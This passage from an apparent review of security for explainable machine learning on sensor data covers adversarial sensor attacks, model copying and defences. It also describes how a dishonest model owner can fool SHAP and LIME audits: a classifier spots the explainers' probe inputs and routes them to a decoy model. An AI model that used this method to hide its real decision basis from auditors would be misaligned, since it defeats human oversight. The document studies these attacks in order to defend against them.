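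The paper argues that attackers can't avoid this detection method because they can't change the untouched sensors' readings. That is an advantage over comparing attribution maps. But the tested attacks were designed only to fool the full model. An attacker who knew about the detector could choose a false class that is also plausible given the other sensors' data, or take over two devices so that removing either one leaves false data from the other. The paper tested neither approach, and the attacks it did test used data from only two people.

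### Models built to deceive explainers

When the model's owner is dishonest, an explanation can be false even if the input is genuine and the explainer works as designed. Nazat and colleagues tested this on two datasets for detecting misbehaving vehicles. VeReMi contains simulated messages between vehicles, from which they used three position and three speed values. The second, Sensor, has ten features, such as lane alignment and message timing.

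They used a method that Slack and colleagues published in 2020. It exploits the unrealistic inputs that SHAP and LIME send to a model. The dishonest owner trains a classifier to recognise these probes and combines two models:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} b(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks real,} \\ u(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a probe.} \end{cases}$$

The biased model $b$ makes the real decisions using a single feature that the owner wants to hide. The decoy $u$ uses an unrelated column that the researchers added to the data. The explainer mostly receives the decoy's outputs, so it reports the unrelated column as important.

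Nazat and colleagues repeated the test a hundred times for each explainer and dataset. They also varied how well the owner's classifier recognised probes, measured by its F1 score.

| Dataset | Explainer | Usual result over repeated tests | F1 at which hiding began to work |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeReMi | SHAP | Unrelated column first, hidden feature often second | 0.4 |
| VeReMi | LIME | Unrelated column first, hidden feature often second | 0.6 |
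| Sensor | SHAP | Unrelated column first, hidden feature still ranked high | about 0.7 |
| Sensor | LIME | Owner failed to hide the feature | about 0.7 |

In three of the four cases, the deception usually succeeded in ranking the wrong feature first. Nazat and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the hidden feature still ranked high, which gives analysts a chance to notice it. That chance seems small, because an analyst who sees vehicle position in second place has no reason to suspect that it alone decides the outcome. A real owner would also pick a more plausible decoy than an unrelated column.

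The trick may work even better on time series. An explainer that replaces scattered time steps with zeros or averages creates jagged curves, which a classifier should easily distinguish from real recordings. Nobody in these studies tested this. Gradient maps don't need such altered inputs, so the trick wouldn't work on them, although the owner could look for another.

An auditor with access to the model could test it without an explainer, for example by collecting pairs of real records that differ mainly in vehicle position and checking whether the predictions change. Because both records in a pair are real, the owner's classifier would have no probes to recognise.

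### Remedies and their costs

The evidence for withholding or blurring explanations is mixed. In one image study from the review by Oksuz and colleagues, clipping, masking and adding noise reduced leakage about the training data by 46.5% to 95%, and the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness on average. In another, slightly perturbing the explanations changed the accuracy of a stolen model by no more than 0.65 percentage points. When a defence added noise only to the predictions, attacks that used the explanations still worked well.

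For time series, an operator could show one score per channel instead of one per time step. A cardiologist would then no longer see which part of the heartbeat mattered, while an attacker would still learn which sensor to target. It may be better to limit who sees the explanation. Security staff need to know why a detector flagged a connection, but the sender doesn't. Patients and drivers may have a stronger claim to an explanation, and restricting access would make decisions harder for them to challenge.

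*Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (2025) proposes a compromise for rule-based models. The service gives an accurate rule for each positive prediction, but no feature weights and no explanation for negative predictions. Attackers can still place their next query just outside the limits stated in past rules. If a positive prediction means an alarm, staff would also get no explanation when an attack succeeds in preventing one.

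Query limits slow down an attacker who is trying to copy a model. With 100 queries, CUTPURSE sometimes did worse than Autolycus, but in the reported examples it did better with 250. A bedside monitor that makes one prediction a minute makes 1,440 a day, so a limit low enough to prevent copying could also interrupt normal monitoring. Oksuz and colleagues add that an attacker can spread queries over several accounts, and that attacks using counterfactuals may need so few queries that they look like ordinary use.

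Checking several explainers helps when they fail in different ways. On the Sensor data, LIME revealed the feature that the owner had kept out of SHAP's explanations. On VeReMi, the same method of hiding worked against both explainers, because both rely on probes. When Munilla and Khammas added an unrelated feature to their data, LIME ranked it first after an attack, while SHAP kept more of the original ranking. Neither method is reliably safer. A useful pair would combine an explainer that uses probes with one that uses gradients, but the two often disagree even on unaltered recordings. Staff would need time to investigate harmless disagreements, and the extra computation could delay alarms.

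In the activity study, training with randomly missing sensors left average precision at 0.98, although precision for walking fell from 1.00 to 0.97. But this training didn't make the model hard to attack. For nearly three-quarters of the pairs of real and false activities, every attack through the ankle device gave the false activity a high probability. The training helped because predictions could be compared with and without each device, and because the model could keep working without a tampered one. Even then, precision for climbing stairs fell to 0.71 without the ankle device. Adding sensors that measure the same movements would help, but patients would have to wear more devices, each of which an attacker could target.
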